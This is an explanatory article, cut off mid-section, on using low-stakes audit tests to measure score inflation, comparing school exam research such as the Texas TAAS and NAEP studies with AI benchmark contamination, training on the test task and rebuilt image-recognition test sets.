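# Using Low-Stakes Audit Tests to Estimate Inflation in AI Benchmark Scores

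## Score inflation and the logic of an audit test

Score inflation is a rise in a test score that exceeds the rise in the skill the test is meant to measure. Education researchers have studied it since the early 1990s, mostly in the United States, where governments reward and punish schools according to exam results. Researchers usually compare the rise in exam scores with the rise in scores on an audit test, which is a second test of the same subject that people have little reason to prepare for.

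The method also applies to artificial intelligence. AI developers advertise their models' scores on public tests called benchmarks and compete to top the rankings. A benchmark used this way, or headline benchmark, corresponds to the high-stakes school exam. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, found that scores rose in 2025 across language, reasoning, coding and mathematics, and that doubts about the benchmarks' reliability grew. A second test of the same skill, which developers had little reason or opportunity to prepare for, can show how much of the rise also appears outside the headline benchmark.

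### Tests as samples

A typical American high school student knows about 11,000 root words, while a vocabulary test might contain 40. The education blogger Eduwonkette (2008) gave these figures in *Why We Should Care About Test Score Inflation*, retelling an example from Daniel Koretz, a Harvard specialist in testing. The 40 words matter mainly as a sample for estimating how many of the 11,000 a student knows. Testing specialists call the full set of 11,000 the domain.

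Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, holds that the conclusions people draw from test scores can be valid or invalid, but the test itself cannot. In *What is the right way of assessing AI?*, No More Marking applies this principle to chatbots that pass law and medical exams, arguing that a pass matters only to the extent that it supports a conclusion about something beyond the exam.

Any choice of 40 words will favour some students over others, since one happens to know "feckless" and another "parsimonious". That luck averages out over many students, but the effect of preparation does not. Koretz imagines stopping every applicant on the way to the test and teaching them the 40 words. Scores rise sharply while vocabularies grow by less than half of one percent, and the ranking now depends largely on who paid attention during the lesson, even though nothing is wrong with the test itself. Sampling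 works because people who do well on one part of a domain tend to do well on the rest. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, point out that this link weakens once teachers and students concentrate on the sampled part.

An AI benchmark is a sample too. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) adopts an earlier definition of a benchmark as a dataset of questions or tasks combined with a metric, a rule that turns a model's answers into a score. The most familiar metric is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. A model learns from its training data, and researchers then measure it on a separate set of questions, called the test set. Keeping the two separate was easier when researchers assembled both themselves. Language models now learn from enormous quantities of web text, and *The Emerging Science of Machine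 Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that evaluators neither know nor control what a model saw.

Studies in this field often report score gains in percentage points or standard deviations. A rise in accuracy from 60% to 80% is 20 percentage points, even though the model gets a third more questions right. School researchers often prefer standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average, because two exams rarely share a scale. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of one standard deviation moves a student from the middle of the group to above about 84% of it.

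### High and low stakes

A school test has high stakes when educators or students feel strong pressure to raise its scores, even if there are no formal penalties. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, notes that the first empirical study to identify score inflation took place in a district where teachers felt such pressure but faced no tangible sanctions. A low-stakes test has few consequences for the people whose work it reflects, so they have little reason to teach to it. The standard American example is the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal survey exam that schools rarely prepare for.

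For an AI developer, the stakes are commercial and reputational. A new model's benchmark results feature in its launch announcement, place it in public rankings and help to sell it. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), customers use scores as a stand-in for abilities they cannot check directly, investors fund high scorers, and the press amplifies the scores it chooses to cover. The heads of technology companies now cite their models' results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 college-level questions, to shareholders, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) divides a developer's investment into genuine quality and benchmark-specific optimisation, and argues that the incentive to influence a benchmark's design grows with the stakes attached to it.

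The pressure falls on the company, which chooses the training data and the settings for each test. A benchmark can therefore serve as an audit if developers do not care about the result, or if they care but cannot get access to the questions. Secrecy matters more here than in schools because, as *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) observes, AI evaluations lack the proctors and identity checks of important human exams.

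### Three routes to an inflated score

Teachers can shift lesson time toward the topics an exam covers, which Koretz calls reallocation. He compares two eighth-grade algebra standards in New York, which the state's curriculum did not rank by importance. The state exam tested one of them, on angles formed by parallel and intersecting lines, six times in four years. It never tested the other, on representing numerical information arithmetically, algebraically and graphically. A teacher who noticed this could drop the untested topic. The students would know the material on angles well, but their scores would still overstate their knowledge of algebra.

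Koretz and Béguin make this precise by treating a test as a collection of elements of performance. An element's test weight is the amount by which the score changes when performance on that element changes. Its inference weight is its importance to the conclusion that people want to draw. In the simplest case, where score and skill are both weighted sums on the same scale,

inflation = Σ (tᵢ − wᵢ) × Δpᵢ

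where Δpᵢ is the change in performance on element i, tᵢ its test weight and wᵢ its inference weight. Take two equally important topics, only one of them on the test. If students improve by 20 points on the tested topic and stand still on the other, the score rises by 20 and the skill by 10.

AI developers reallocate when they choose a model's training data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) reports that the makers of Gemma and Llama 3, two families of language models, chose their mixtures of training data through extensive trials scored on benchmarks. Branford and Kraft report a more specific suspicion that developers pick training examples closely resembling the tasks in SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark.

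Koretz calls preparation aimed at incidental features of a test "coaching". One preparation book for the Massachusetts exam told students that questions on the Pythagorean theorem generally have whole-number answers, so they could memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. Such coaching inflates even the score on the tested topic, because a student can answer the question correctly without understanding the theorem.

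Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues looked for an AI counterpart in 56 language models from 2022–2024. With computing power held equal, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The newer models' lead vanished after the researchers gave every model the same additional training on similar tasks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports a similar result in mathematical reasoning. Variants of one model, specially trained for reasoning, outscored the original by 27 points on average. That lead nearly disappeared after all the models, including the original, were trained on one worked example and then on the benchmark's questions without the answers.

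Training on the benchmark's own questions does not seem to have undermined that experiment, because when Wang and Heckel trained models on half of one benchmark and tested them on the other half, accuracy barely differed between the halves. One group of models, which had been trained on the outputs of a stronger model, kept a real advantage.

Some practice makes a score more accurate. Young children who have never filled in a machine-read answer sheet need a few minutes with one before the test can measure anything else. Similarly, Wang and Heckel found that when models had not been trained for a clinical benchmark, their unfamiliarity with it hid much of what they could do. But if an older model scored badly because the format was unfamiliar, a newer model's gain overstates the growth in skill, even though the newer score is more accurate.

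**Seeing the questions.** The lesson on the 40 vocabulary words is the pure case, and cheating by teachers has a similar effect. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, describe a retest of more than 100 Chicago classrooms chosen with the help of a cheating-detection algorithm. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms the algorithm had flagged for likely cheating. Unflagged classrooms with large gains kept them, so a large gain did not prove inflation. Researchers dispute how much of the national problem comes from cheating. *Source of Lake Wobegon* challenges those who blame high stakes and test preparation, and stresses cheating where nobody guards against it.

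The AI version is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test questions, answers or close copies of them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that base models, which have not yet gone through the later stages of training, reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. Removing exact copies from the training data can still leave material such as paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions, according to Song, Yan and colleagues in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026).

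Contamination is one form of benchmark overfitting, which is any tuning to a benchmark that raises the score more than the skill behind it. A model can overfit without having seen any test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed this with two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no apparent advantage on these at first, but one appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice style. Memorised questions would have helped in either style, so practice with multiple choice better explains the advantage.

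A developer can also overfit by testing many versions of a model and keeping whichever scores best. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, however, found little sign of this in more than one hundred competitions where entrants repeatedly checked their progress on one test set before a final ranking on another.

### What the second test adds

Every gain on a headline benchmark has two parts:

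headline gain = real gain + inflation

Headline scores alone cannot separate real gains from inflation. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Position* about MMLU, where the steady rise in average accuracy could reflect better models, questions that have become too easy, or contamination. If the gain on an audit test equals the real gain, subtracting it from the headline gain gives the inflation.

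Suppose an older and a newer model take both tests, with these invented results:

| | Headline benchmark | Audit test | Level gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Older model | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Newer model | 80% | 57% | 23 points |
| Gain | 20 points | 12 points | |

The level gap is one model's headline score minus its audit score at one point in time. The gain gap is the headline gain minus the audit gain between the same two models or dates, in the same units. The inflated share is the gain gap divided by the headline gain. With a headline gain of 20 points and an audit gain of 12, the gain gap is 8 points and the inflated share is 8 ÷ 20, or 40%.

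The audit test may be harder than the benchmark, so the newer model's level gap of 23 points should not be read as inflation. If nobody had prepared for either test and the newer model had scored 65% on the audit, both models would show a level gap of 15 points, both tests would show a gain of 20, and the inflated share would be zero. Comparing gains removes a constant difference in difficulty, provided that a given improvement in skill raises scores by the same number of points on each test.

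The subtraction also assumes that the two tests cover the same domain. If they do not, gains can diverge for reasons other than inflation, such as a closer match between one test and the curriculum. This happens even when the stakes are low. In the 1970s, Iowa eighth-graders' scores on one standard test fell nearly twice as fast as the same groups' scores on another test taken a year later. Koretz therefore treats a divergence as a sign of likely inflation when it is large and the two tests support similar conclusions.

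Preparation must also inflate only the headline score. If developers have prepared for the audit as well, or if practice for one test helps with the other, the audit gain is inflated too and the gain gap is too small. Multiple-choice practice, for example, can help equally on two multiple-choice tests, so an audit in the same format as the headline test may expose memorised questions but miss coaching entirely. Developers' access to test questions also matters. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and then advertised a model's score on it. Branford and Kraft note that only a verbal agreement barred the company from training on the questions.

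Finally, the two tests must be given under the same conditions. Students who know that an audit has no consequences may not try hard, and schools may excuse different pupils from each exam. Low effort that stays the same from year to year distorts the level gap but largely cancels out of the gain gap, while a change in effort distorts the gain gap too. For AI models, the main concern is the harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, limits and scoring code used to test a model. A newer model that is allowed a calculator on the headline benchmark but not on the audit will appear to have an inflated gain. Both tests must also use the same model. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the published results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

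## School tests: gains on state exams compared with gains on audit tests

In the late 1980s John Cannell reported that almost every American state described its own students as above the national average. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. It may be partly explained by test publishers comparing students with a national sample that may have taken the test years earlier. Another possible explanation was that schools were teaching to the test. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, investigated this directly by giving students a test that their district had stopped using four years before.

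### A district that changed its test

The study covered third-graders in a large, poor city district that the researchers promised not to name. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test, Test C, until spring 1986, then switched to another, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 students in 36 schools and compared the results with the district's records.

They measured scores in grade equivalents. A typical third-grader scores 3.7 in spring, and 0.1 represents one month of schooling. In mathematics, the median school scored as follows:

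| Year | Test | Grade equivalent |
|---|---|---:|
| 1986 | Test C, the district's official test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, newly introduced | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given again by the researchers | 3.83 |

Scores dropped by about half a school year when Test B replaced Test C, presumably in part because the new test was unfamiliar and otherwise because its national comparison group was tougher. By 1990 the median school's score on Test B had recovered fully, but its score on Test C was four months lower than in 1986. When the researchers updated Test C's comparison group to match Test B's, the 1990 Test C score fell to a grade equivalent of 3.7, six months below the score on Test B, the high-stakes test.

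No students took Test C in 1987, so the gap in gains cannot be calculated for the three years in which Test B scores were rising. There was a gap in score levels in 1990, and the researchers had to rule out explanations other than score inflation, such as a change in the student population. But the typical school's minority enrolment had changed by less than two percentage points, and the share of students on free lunches was almost unrelated to the fall in Test C scores.

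Low effort was a more serious possibility, since students had nothing to gain from the researchers' test. To check, the researchers gave about 135 students a parallel form of Test B, with different questions built to the same plan. This test did not count either, but the students' median scores stayed within one academic month and two percentile points of their official ones. Practice on the official test a few weeks earlier may have raised the second score a little, but a lack of effort large enough to produce a six-month gap should still have shown up in these scores.

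Results on the parallel form also suggest that students had not simply learned the answers to the official questions. Their advantage carried over to new questions of the same kind, though not to a different test. An AI benchmark rebuilt with new questions written by the original method resembles the parallel form, so it could miss the same kind of inflation.

The result also held on a test that the researchers wrote themselves, so it did not depend on some oddity of Test C. Their test covered the same content as Test B but included open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer. Because such questions are harder for anybody, the researchers used students in two other districts, where Test B was not the high-stakes exam, to work out which scores on the two tests were equivalent. After this correction, students still scored seven months and 15 percentile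 points lower in mathematics on the new test than on Test B, and three months and 7 points lower in reading.

Another comparison used roughly 750 students who took both commercial tests in 1990. In mathematics, the median student ranked at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and at the 51st on Test C. The corresponding ranks were 48th and 35th in vocabulary, and 42nd and 38th in reading, where grade equivalents did not differ.

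The evidence for inflation is weaker in reading. The median school's reading score fell by eight months when the district changed tests and recovered by only one month over the next three years. There was little recent gain to inflate, which may be why Tests B and C agreed so closely in 1990. Even so, reading scores on Test C had fallen by about four months since 1986, much as mathematics scores had.

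Schools also varied widely around these averages. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower in mathematics on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower. Another five scored higher on Test C, by three months at most. A single district-wide correction for inflation would have been far too small for some schools and too large for others.

### The National Assessment of Educational Progress

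Retests like this need a cooperative district, which is hard to find. One district left the study weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified. To compare whole states, researchers usually use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government has run since 1969. NAEP began reporting state results in 1990, at first only for states that volunteered. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which tied consequences for schools to state exam results, also required states to take part in NAEP every two years if they wanted federal money for schools with low-income students.

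In each state, around 1,750 students from 100 schools take NAEP in a given subject and grade. Each student answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover far more material than an ordinary exam. It produces no scores for individual students or schools, so schools have little to gain by preparing for it. Trained administrators give the test instead of the students' teachers, and a national panel, not a state, decides what it should cover.

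For these reasons, Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, recommend checking gains on state exams against NAEP or a similar test. They call NAEP "low-stakes, but not no-stakes", since politicians and newspapers compare states' results.

### Kentucky and Texas

Kentucky tied bonuses and sanctions to its state exam, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). Education Week (1998) reported that teachers statewide could earn bonuses totaling millions of dollars if their schools' scores improved enough, while other schools faced sanctions such as outside intervention. Scores rose quickly. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1998), Koretz and Sheila Barron examined how much of the rise was real. Later RAND researchers cite the study as evidence of score inflation.

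*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey of Kentucky teachers. They attributed the first gains in their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. Teachers had no obvious reason to play down their own success, so their answers deserve some weight, although they could only estimate the causes.

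The most famous gains came from Texas, where students had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate from high school and the results affected appraisals of teachers and principals. Admirers called the rise in scores the "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared this rise with the state's progress on NAEP.

Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations on TAAS and by 0.13 on NAEP, a gap of 0.18. If the NAEP gain is the real one, 58% of the TAAS gain (0.18 ÷ 0.31) was inflation. Black and Hispanic students gained more on TAAS, up to 0.49, but students of colour gained only 0.15 on NAEP.

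The difference between groups mattered because Texas also took credit for closing the gap between white and minority students. The gap between black and white students on TAAS had shrunk to about half the size of the gap on NAEP, which was growing slightly. Uneven inflation could produce this pattern, and schools with many poor students were under the most pressure to prepare for TAAS. Some students may also have reached the top of the TAAS scale and had no room to show further progress. That would narrow the gap artificially, but it would also hold down the average TAAS gain, so gains on a harder exam might have diverged even more from those on NAEP.

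Some of the gains in Texas were real. In fourth-grade mathematics, NAEP scores rose by between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations from 1992 to 1996, depending on the group, which was well above the national gain. The TAAS gains were even larger, but they cover 1994 to 1998, so the comparison is inexact. In fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade mathematics, the state's progress on NAEP was close to the national trend.

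Even the NAEP gains may have slightly overstated how much students improved. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas was excluding more students with disabilities from the test, and that more students were repeating a grade or dropping out. All three changes would raise the average score even if students learned no more than before.

The study by Klein and colleagues appeared two weeks before the 2000 presidential election and seemed to contradict an earlier report from another team at RAND. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* reviewed the dispute. The earlier team had praised Texas's performance on NAEP after adjusting for students' backgrounds, while Klein and colleagues asked whether NAEP confirmed the size of the gains on TAAS. Texas students could have done well on NAEP given their backgrounds even if their TAAS gains were inflated.

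In a smaller experiment, about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools took TAAS and then, a few weeks later, two science tests and an open-ended mathematics test. Students who did well on TAAS mathematics tended to do well on the open-ended mathematics test too, with a correlation of 0.46. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means no such link.) Averaging students' scores by school normally strengthens correlations, because individual luck cancels out. It did so among the three extra tests, which had school-level correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with one another, but the correlation between TAAS mathematics and the open-ended mathematics test fell to 0.02.

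In other words, a school's TAAS average barely predicted how its students would do on another test. Differences in how intensively schools prepared for TAAS could explain this, since preparation would move whole schools up the ranking. But the 20 schools came from one part of the state, and Klein and colleagues declined to generalise from them.

### When the tests cover different things

Scores may have risen faster on TAAS than on NAEP because TAAS matched the state's curriculum more closely, rather than because of inflation. Klein and colleagues questioned how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas from elsewhere, but they had not compared the content of the two tests in detail.

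Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. He then investigated the cause in Texas by looking at individual questions on NAEP and the state exam, TAAS. NAEP includes questions that require written answers and allows calculators or rulers on many multiple-choice questions, but these differences did not explain why scores rose faster on TAAS. Differences in skills and format between the two exams did explain the extra TAAS gains in fourth grade, but not in eighth.

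The fourth-grade result can be read in two ways. A defender of TAAS could say that students learned what Texas asked them to learn, and that NAEP tested something else. A critic could reply that parents take a mathematics score as evidence about mathematics in general, so they need to know if progress is confined to the skills and formats on one exam. In Koretz and Béguin's terms, the defender and the critic disagree about the inference weights. Comparing scores cannot settle that disagreement, because it depends on what people want the score to mean. The eighth-grade result is harder to defend on either reading, since the extra gain remained after Jacob accounted for differences between the exams.

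### Hundreds of state trends

Researchers studied Texas and Kentucky because their gains were so large, which makes them poor guides to the typical state. Two studies pooled several states. Ho found that from 2003 to 2005, state test scores in 26 states rose by an average of 0.08 standard deviations more than NAEP scores. Jacob found the same two-year difference in four states during the 1990s. Neither figure accounts for random error in the trends.

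*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) is a much larger analysis. It covers reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8, in all 50 states and Washington DC, from 2009 to 2024. Most of the trends span two years, to match NAEP's schedule.

Only 750 of about 1,400 possible state trends were usable. States often replace their exams or change their passing marks, which makes earlier and later scores impossible to compare. From 2013 to 2015, when many states adopted new exams, only one scale in six stayed the same. The researchers searched official documents for such breaks. They then rechecked every trend that differed from the NAEP trend by more than 0.15 standard deviations. They mixed in some trends with small differences as decoys, so that they would not know which were which. This second search found a few more exam changes, none of them among the decoys.

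They then left out the period from 2019 to 2022, which lasted three years and included the pandemic. That left 628 pairs of trends. The 327 pairs from 2015 onwards form the main sample.

The model behind the analysis starts from two equations:

observed NAEP change = true NAEP change + error

observed state-test change = true state-test change + error

The "true" change on a test is the change that would appear if the measurement had no random error. A true change on a state test can consist largely of inflation rather than a change in skill. The researchers assume that the errors average out to zero and are unrelated between the two tests. They can then use hundreds of trends to estimate the average true change on each test, how much true changes vary, and how strongly the true changes on the two tests are correlated.

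In the main sample, the average state score rose by 0.029 standard deviations per two-year period while the average NAEP score fell by 0.018, a gap of 0.047. Readers who saw only the state results would have missed the slow decline on the audit test. Over the whole period from 2009, the gap was slightly larger, at 0.051 per two-year period.

The excess was 0.068 from 2009 to 2011, only 0.009 in the following two years, and 0.049 from 2022 to 2024. It was at least as large in reading as in mathematics, unlike in the 1991 study, where the gap was clearer in mathematics.

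An excess of 0.05 is a little over half the 0.08 found in the earlier studies. One possible reason is that the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 reduced the number of schools under serious pressure, as Ho and Polikoff describe. But adding the years from 2009 to 2015 barely changes the average, so the law cannot be the whole explanation. The earlier studies also covered fewer states and years, and may have happened to include unusually large differences.

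It is unclear how much of the 0.05 is inflation. The researchers call it a "bias" only in the statistical sense that state trends are higher on average than NAEP trends. They point out that it is consistent with both score inflation and a closer match between state exams and what schools in the state teach.

### Noise in the audit

Two-year changes in states' NAEP scores had a reliability of 0.45, meaning that only 45% of the variation between states reflected real differences. The rest came from chance, mainly from which students happened to be in the sample. The typical error in one state's NAEP change was 0.047 standard deviations, the same as the average excess the researchers were trying to detect. A comparison for one state over two years is therefore weak evidence of whether its exam is inflated. The average is trustworthy only because it draws on hundreds of comparisons.

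Nearly every student takes the state exams, so their trends have almost no sampling error, and their reliability is 0.99 when no other error is counted. But the trends also contain what the researchers call linking error. An exam changes its questions each year, and testing companies keep the scale steady by repeating some old questions to link one year's scores to the next. A different choice of repeated questions would have produced a slightly different trend.

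States do not publish the size of the linking error in their exams, so the researchers inferred it. Within a state, changes on the state exam differ more from grade to grade than changes on NAEP do. The researchers used NAEP to estimate how much real progress varies between grades and attributed the remaining variation to linking error. On this estimate, the reliability of state trends falls to between 0.49 and 0.61, only modestly higher than that of NAEP trends.

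Correcting for linking error also changes how closely the two tests agree on which states made progress. If there is assumed to be no linking error, the estimated correlation between true NAEP changes and true state-test changes is 0.58. Allowing for linking error raises it to between 0.74 and 0.83. States that make more progress on one test therefore usually make more on the other. The correlation may be imperfect because some states have more inflation than others, or make more progress on skills that only their own exam emphasises. The average excess stays at 0.047 whatever the size of the linking error, because random errors cancel out in an average.

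### Combining the exam with the audit

State exams and NAEP have unrelated errors, so an estimate that uses both can be more accurate than one that uses NAEP alone. This holds even if the state exam is inflated, because the average amount by which state gains exceed NAEP gains is known and can be subtracted. The method, called empirical Bayes, also pulls extreme results toward the average, because an unusually large change is probably partly luck.

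With the published figures for the main sample, the formula for a typical state comes to roughly

estimated true NAEP change = −0.018 + 0.33 × (NAEP change + 0.018) + 0.18 × (state-test change − 0.029)

where −0.018 and 0.029 are the average changes on the two tests. Suppose a state's NAEP score falls by 0.05 while its own exam score rises by 0.10. The formula gives an estimated fall of about 0.016. Most of the apparent decline on NAEP was probably noise, and the good result on the state exam, though discounted heavily, makes a large decline less likely.

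The researchers compared five ways of estimating a state's true NAEP change. The typical error in the table is the root mean squared error, an average that gives extra weight to large errors.

| Method | Typical error (standard deviations) |
|---|---:|
| State-test change, uncorrected | 0.087 |
| State-test change minus the average excess | 0.074 |
| NAEP change alone | 0.047 |
| State-test change, corrected and pulled toward the average | 0.033 |
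| NAEP and state-test changes combined | 0.027 |

Combining the state exam with NAEP reduces the error by more than 40% compared with NAEP alone. Once the formula has corrected it, the state exam alone also has a smaller error than NAEP, which helps in years without a NAEP test. The researchers tested this by predicting NAEP changes in periods they had left out when fitting the model. The typical error was about 0.03 for 2022 to 2024, 0.048 for 2015 to 2017, and 0.057 for 2017 to 2019. The last two are slightly larger than NAEP's own error in those years.

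The formula corrects for average inflation. If one state inflates its scores far more than the others, the estimate counts 18% of its additional inflation as real progress. This error is acceptable in exchange for a better picture of the whole country, but it makes the formula poorly suited to investigating a particular state. The method also uses NAEP as the standard, so it cannot detect real learning that NAEP doesn't measure.

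### Test preparation or cheating?

In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, Richard Phelps blames lax security and cheating for the inflation that Koretz attributes to test preparation. He calls the evidence for Koretz's view less than abundant and notes that it relies on the 1991 study of unnamed tests in an unnamed district.

The complaint about anonymity is fair, since outsiders cannot check which tests the district used or repeat the comparison there. Later work on Texas and on hundreds of state trends used named states and mostly public data, and it also found state scores rising faster than NAEP scores. But these studies do not establish the cause, because cheating and test preparation can both raise state exam scores without changing NAEP scores.

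Some teachers cheat on state exams. Ho and Polikoff cite an estimate that about 5% of Chicago teachers had probably done so, and a scandal in Atlanta that ended with 11 teachers convicted of racketeering. In Texas, teachers gave TAAS to their own students, which makes cheating easier.

The study that Phelps criticises provides the best evidence against cheating as the main explanation. A teacher who leaks or corrects answers raises scores only on those questions. Students in the unnamed district did just as well on a parallel form with new questions, but much worse on a different test of the same subject. Preparation for a familiar type of question explains both results better than leaked answers do. However, fewer than 140 students in one district took the parallel form, so the result cannot rule out cheating elsewhere. The Kentucky teachers' answers also suggest that cheating was not the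 main explanation.

### Real gains alongside inflation

The Center on Education Policy, a Washington research group, found in 2010 that scores in most states had risen on both the state exam and NAEP. This suggests that at least some of the progress on state exams was real.

NAEP scores might have risen even without exam pressure. To isolate the effect of that pressure, researchers have compared states that introduced consequences for schools under No Child Left Behind with states that already had them. Ho and Polikoff describe one such study, by Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob, that found an improvement of about a quarter of a standard deviation in NAEP scores for elementary school mathematics. Effects in reading were weaker or absent.

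Experts disagree about how impressive the gains on low-stakes tests are. The National Research Council concluded in 2011 that incentive programmes tended to have small effects on these tests, and in several cases effectively none. Some programmes had only small effects even on the tests attached to the incentives. Ho and Polikoff are more positive, partly because of later studies and partly because they think a gain of even 0.2 standard deviations is worthwhile.

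### Audit questions inside the exam

NAEP's regular state results can be used to audit scores only in reading and mathematics, in two grades, every other year, and cannot be used to identify which schools have inflated scores. Koretz and Béguin proposed putting the audit inside the high-stakes exam, a design they call a self-monitoring assessment.

An exam made up mostly of familiar questions can also include audit questions, which test the same material but avoid the recurring features that coaching exploits. An audit question on the Pythagorean theorem, for example, might use a triangle that does not fit the ratios coached students memorise. If scores rise more on the familiar questions than on the audit questions over several years, the difference is a sign of inflation.

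Two of the objections to NAEP don't apply to this design. Students have the same reason to try on every question, particularly if they cannot tell which ones belong to the audit. Both sets of questions also follow the state's curriculum, so a national panel's different priorities can't explain a gap between the scores. Because all students take the exam, researchers can also use this design to compare schools, although a handful of audit questions gives only a rough result for each one.

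Audit questions may be harder than the familiar ones, so their designers need to track how the score difference changes over time, or measure it among students who have not prepared for the exam, as the researchers did with their own test in 1991. Texas released its TAAS questions after every exam, which let teachers see exactly what to practise. If an audit question appears in the next year's preparation book, students can practise it like any other exam question, and the designers have to replace it.

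## Image recognition: test sets rebuilt years later

AI researchers began auditing their own benchmarks in a similar way in 2018, starting with image classifiers, which are models that label photographs as, for example, "frog" or "truck". By then, researchers had competed for almost ten years on two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They routinely tried many designs on the same test images and kept whichever scored best, so some of the gains might not have carried over to new images. To find out, a team led by Benjamin Recht built new test sets using the original procedures and ran existing models on them.

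### Repeating the recipe

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing. Its makers took them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under keywords. They paid students to pick suitable examples, then checked the students' choices.

The collection still had many unused pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, took new ones from the same keywords in the same proportions. Matching the keywords mattered because the most common one for airplanes was "stealth_bomber", and a new set full of airliners would have been a different test. One researcher did the students' job, following their original instructions, and another reviewed the choices. They removed near-copies of existing CIFAR-10 images and ran no classifiers on the new set until it was complete, so that the models'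 mistakes could not influence the selection. The new set, CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 images.

ImageNet was harder to copy. It has 1,000 classes, and its makers collected photographs from websites such as Flickr. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then selected the pictures that matched a given label. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) downloaded Flickr photographs from a similar period and gave workers nearly the same task.

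At least ten workers saw each photograph. The share who selected it, called its selection frequency, roughly measures how clearly it shows the object. The researchers mixed in some original ImageNet pictures, then chose 10,000 new ones with matching selection frequencies to form ImageNetV2.

### Lower scores, undiminished gains

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. Sampling error is too small to explain these drops, since on 10,000 images it is at most about one point either way.

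If the cause were overfitting, newer models should have suffered most, because their designers had more past results to learn from. In fact, the level gap was slightly smaller for the best recent models than for AlexNet, the 2012 model that made neural networks the standard approach to image recognition:

| Model | Original ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Level gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
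| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| PNASNet, the top scorer on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| Gain from AlexNet to PNASNet | 26.4 points | 28.2 points | |

The gain gap between AlexNet and PNASNet is therefore −1.8 points, which means that the audit test shows slightly more progress than the benchmark.

The other models fit the same pattern. When Recht and colleagues plotted each model's new score against its old one, the points lay close to a straight line:

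ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

The constant at the end lowers every score but cancels out of the gains, leaving

new gain = slope × old gain

The inflated share is therefore 1 minus the slope. A slope of 0.6 would mean 40% of the gain was inflation, and a slope of 1 would mean the gain carried over in full. Both slopes here are above 1, so the gains show no sign of inflation, even though every score fell.

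A slope above 1 does not necessarily mean that the old test understated progress. The best CIFAR-10 models were close to 100% on the original images, so they had little room to improve. Between an early neural network and the best model in the study, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 98.4% on the old test and from 77.5% to 95.5% on the new one. The new test shows nearly twice the gain in points. But errors fell by a factor of seven on the old test and five on the new one, so by that measure the old test shows more progress.

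Recht and colleagues found that the ImageNet scores fit a line better on a probit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, the two CIFAR-10 gains are both 0.94 units, while the gain from AlexNet to PNASNet is 0.79 on the old ImageNet test and 0.74 on the new one. The choice of scale can turn a small negative gain gap into a small positive one, but most of the progress was real on any of these scales.

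However, the new tests, like the parallel form in the 1991 school study, could not detect models that had become good only at this kind of question.

### Why the new images were harder

Recht and colleagues divided the fall in accuracy into three parts:

fall = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

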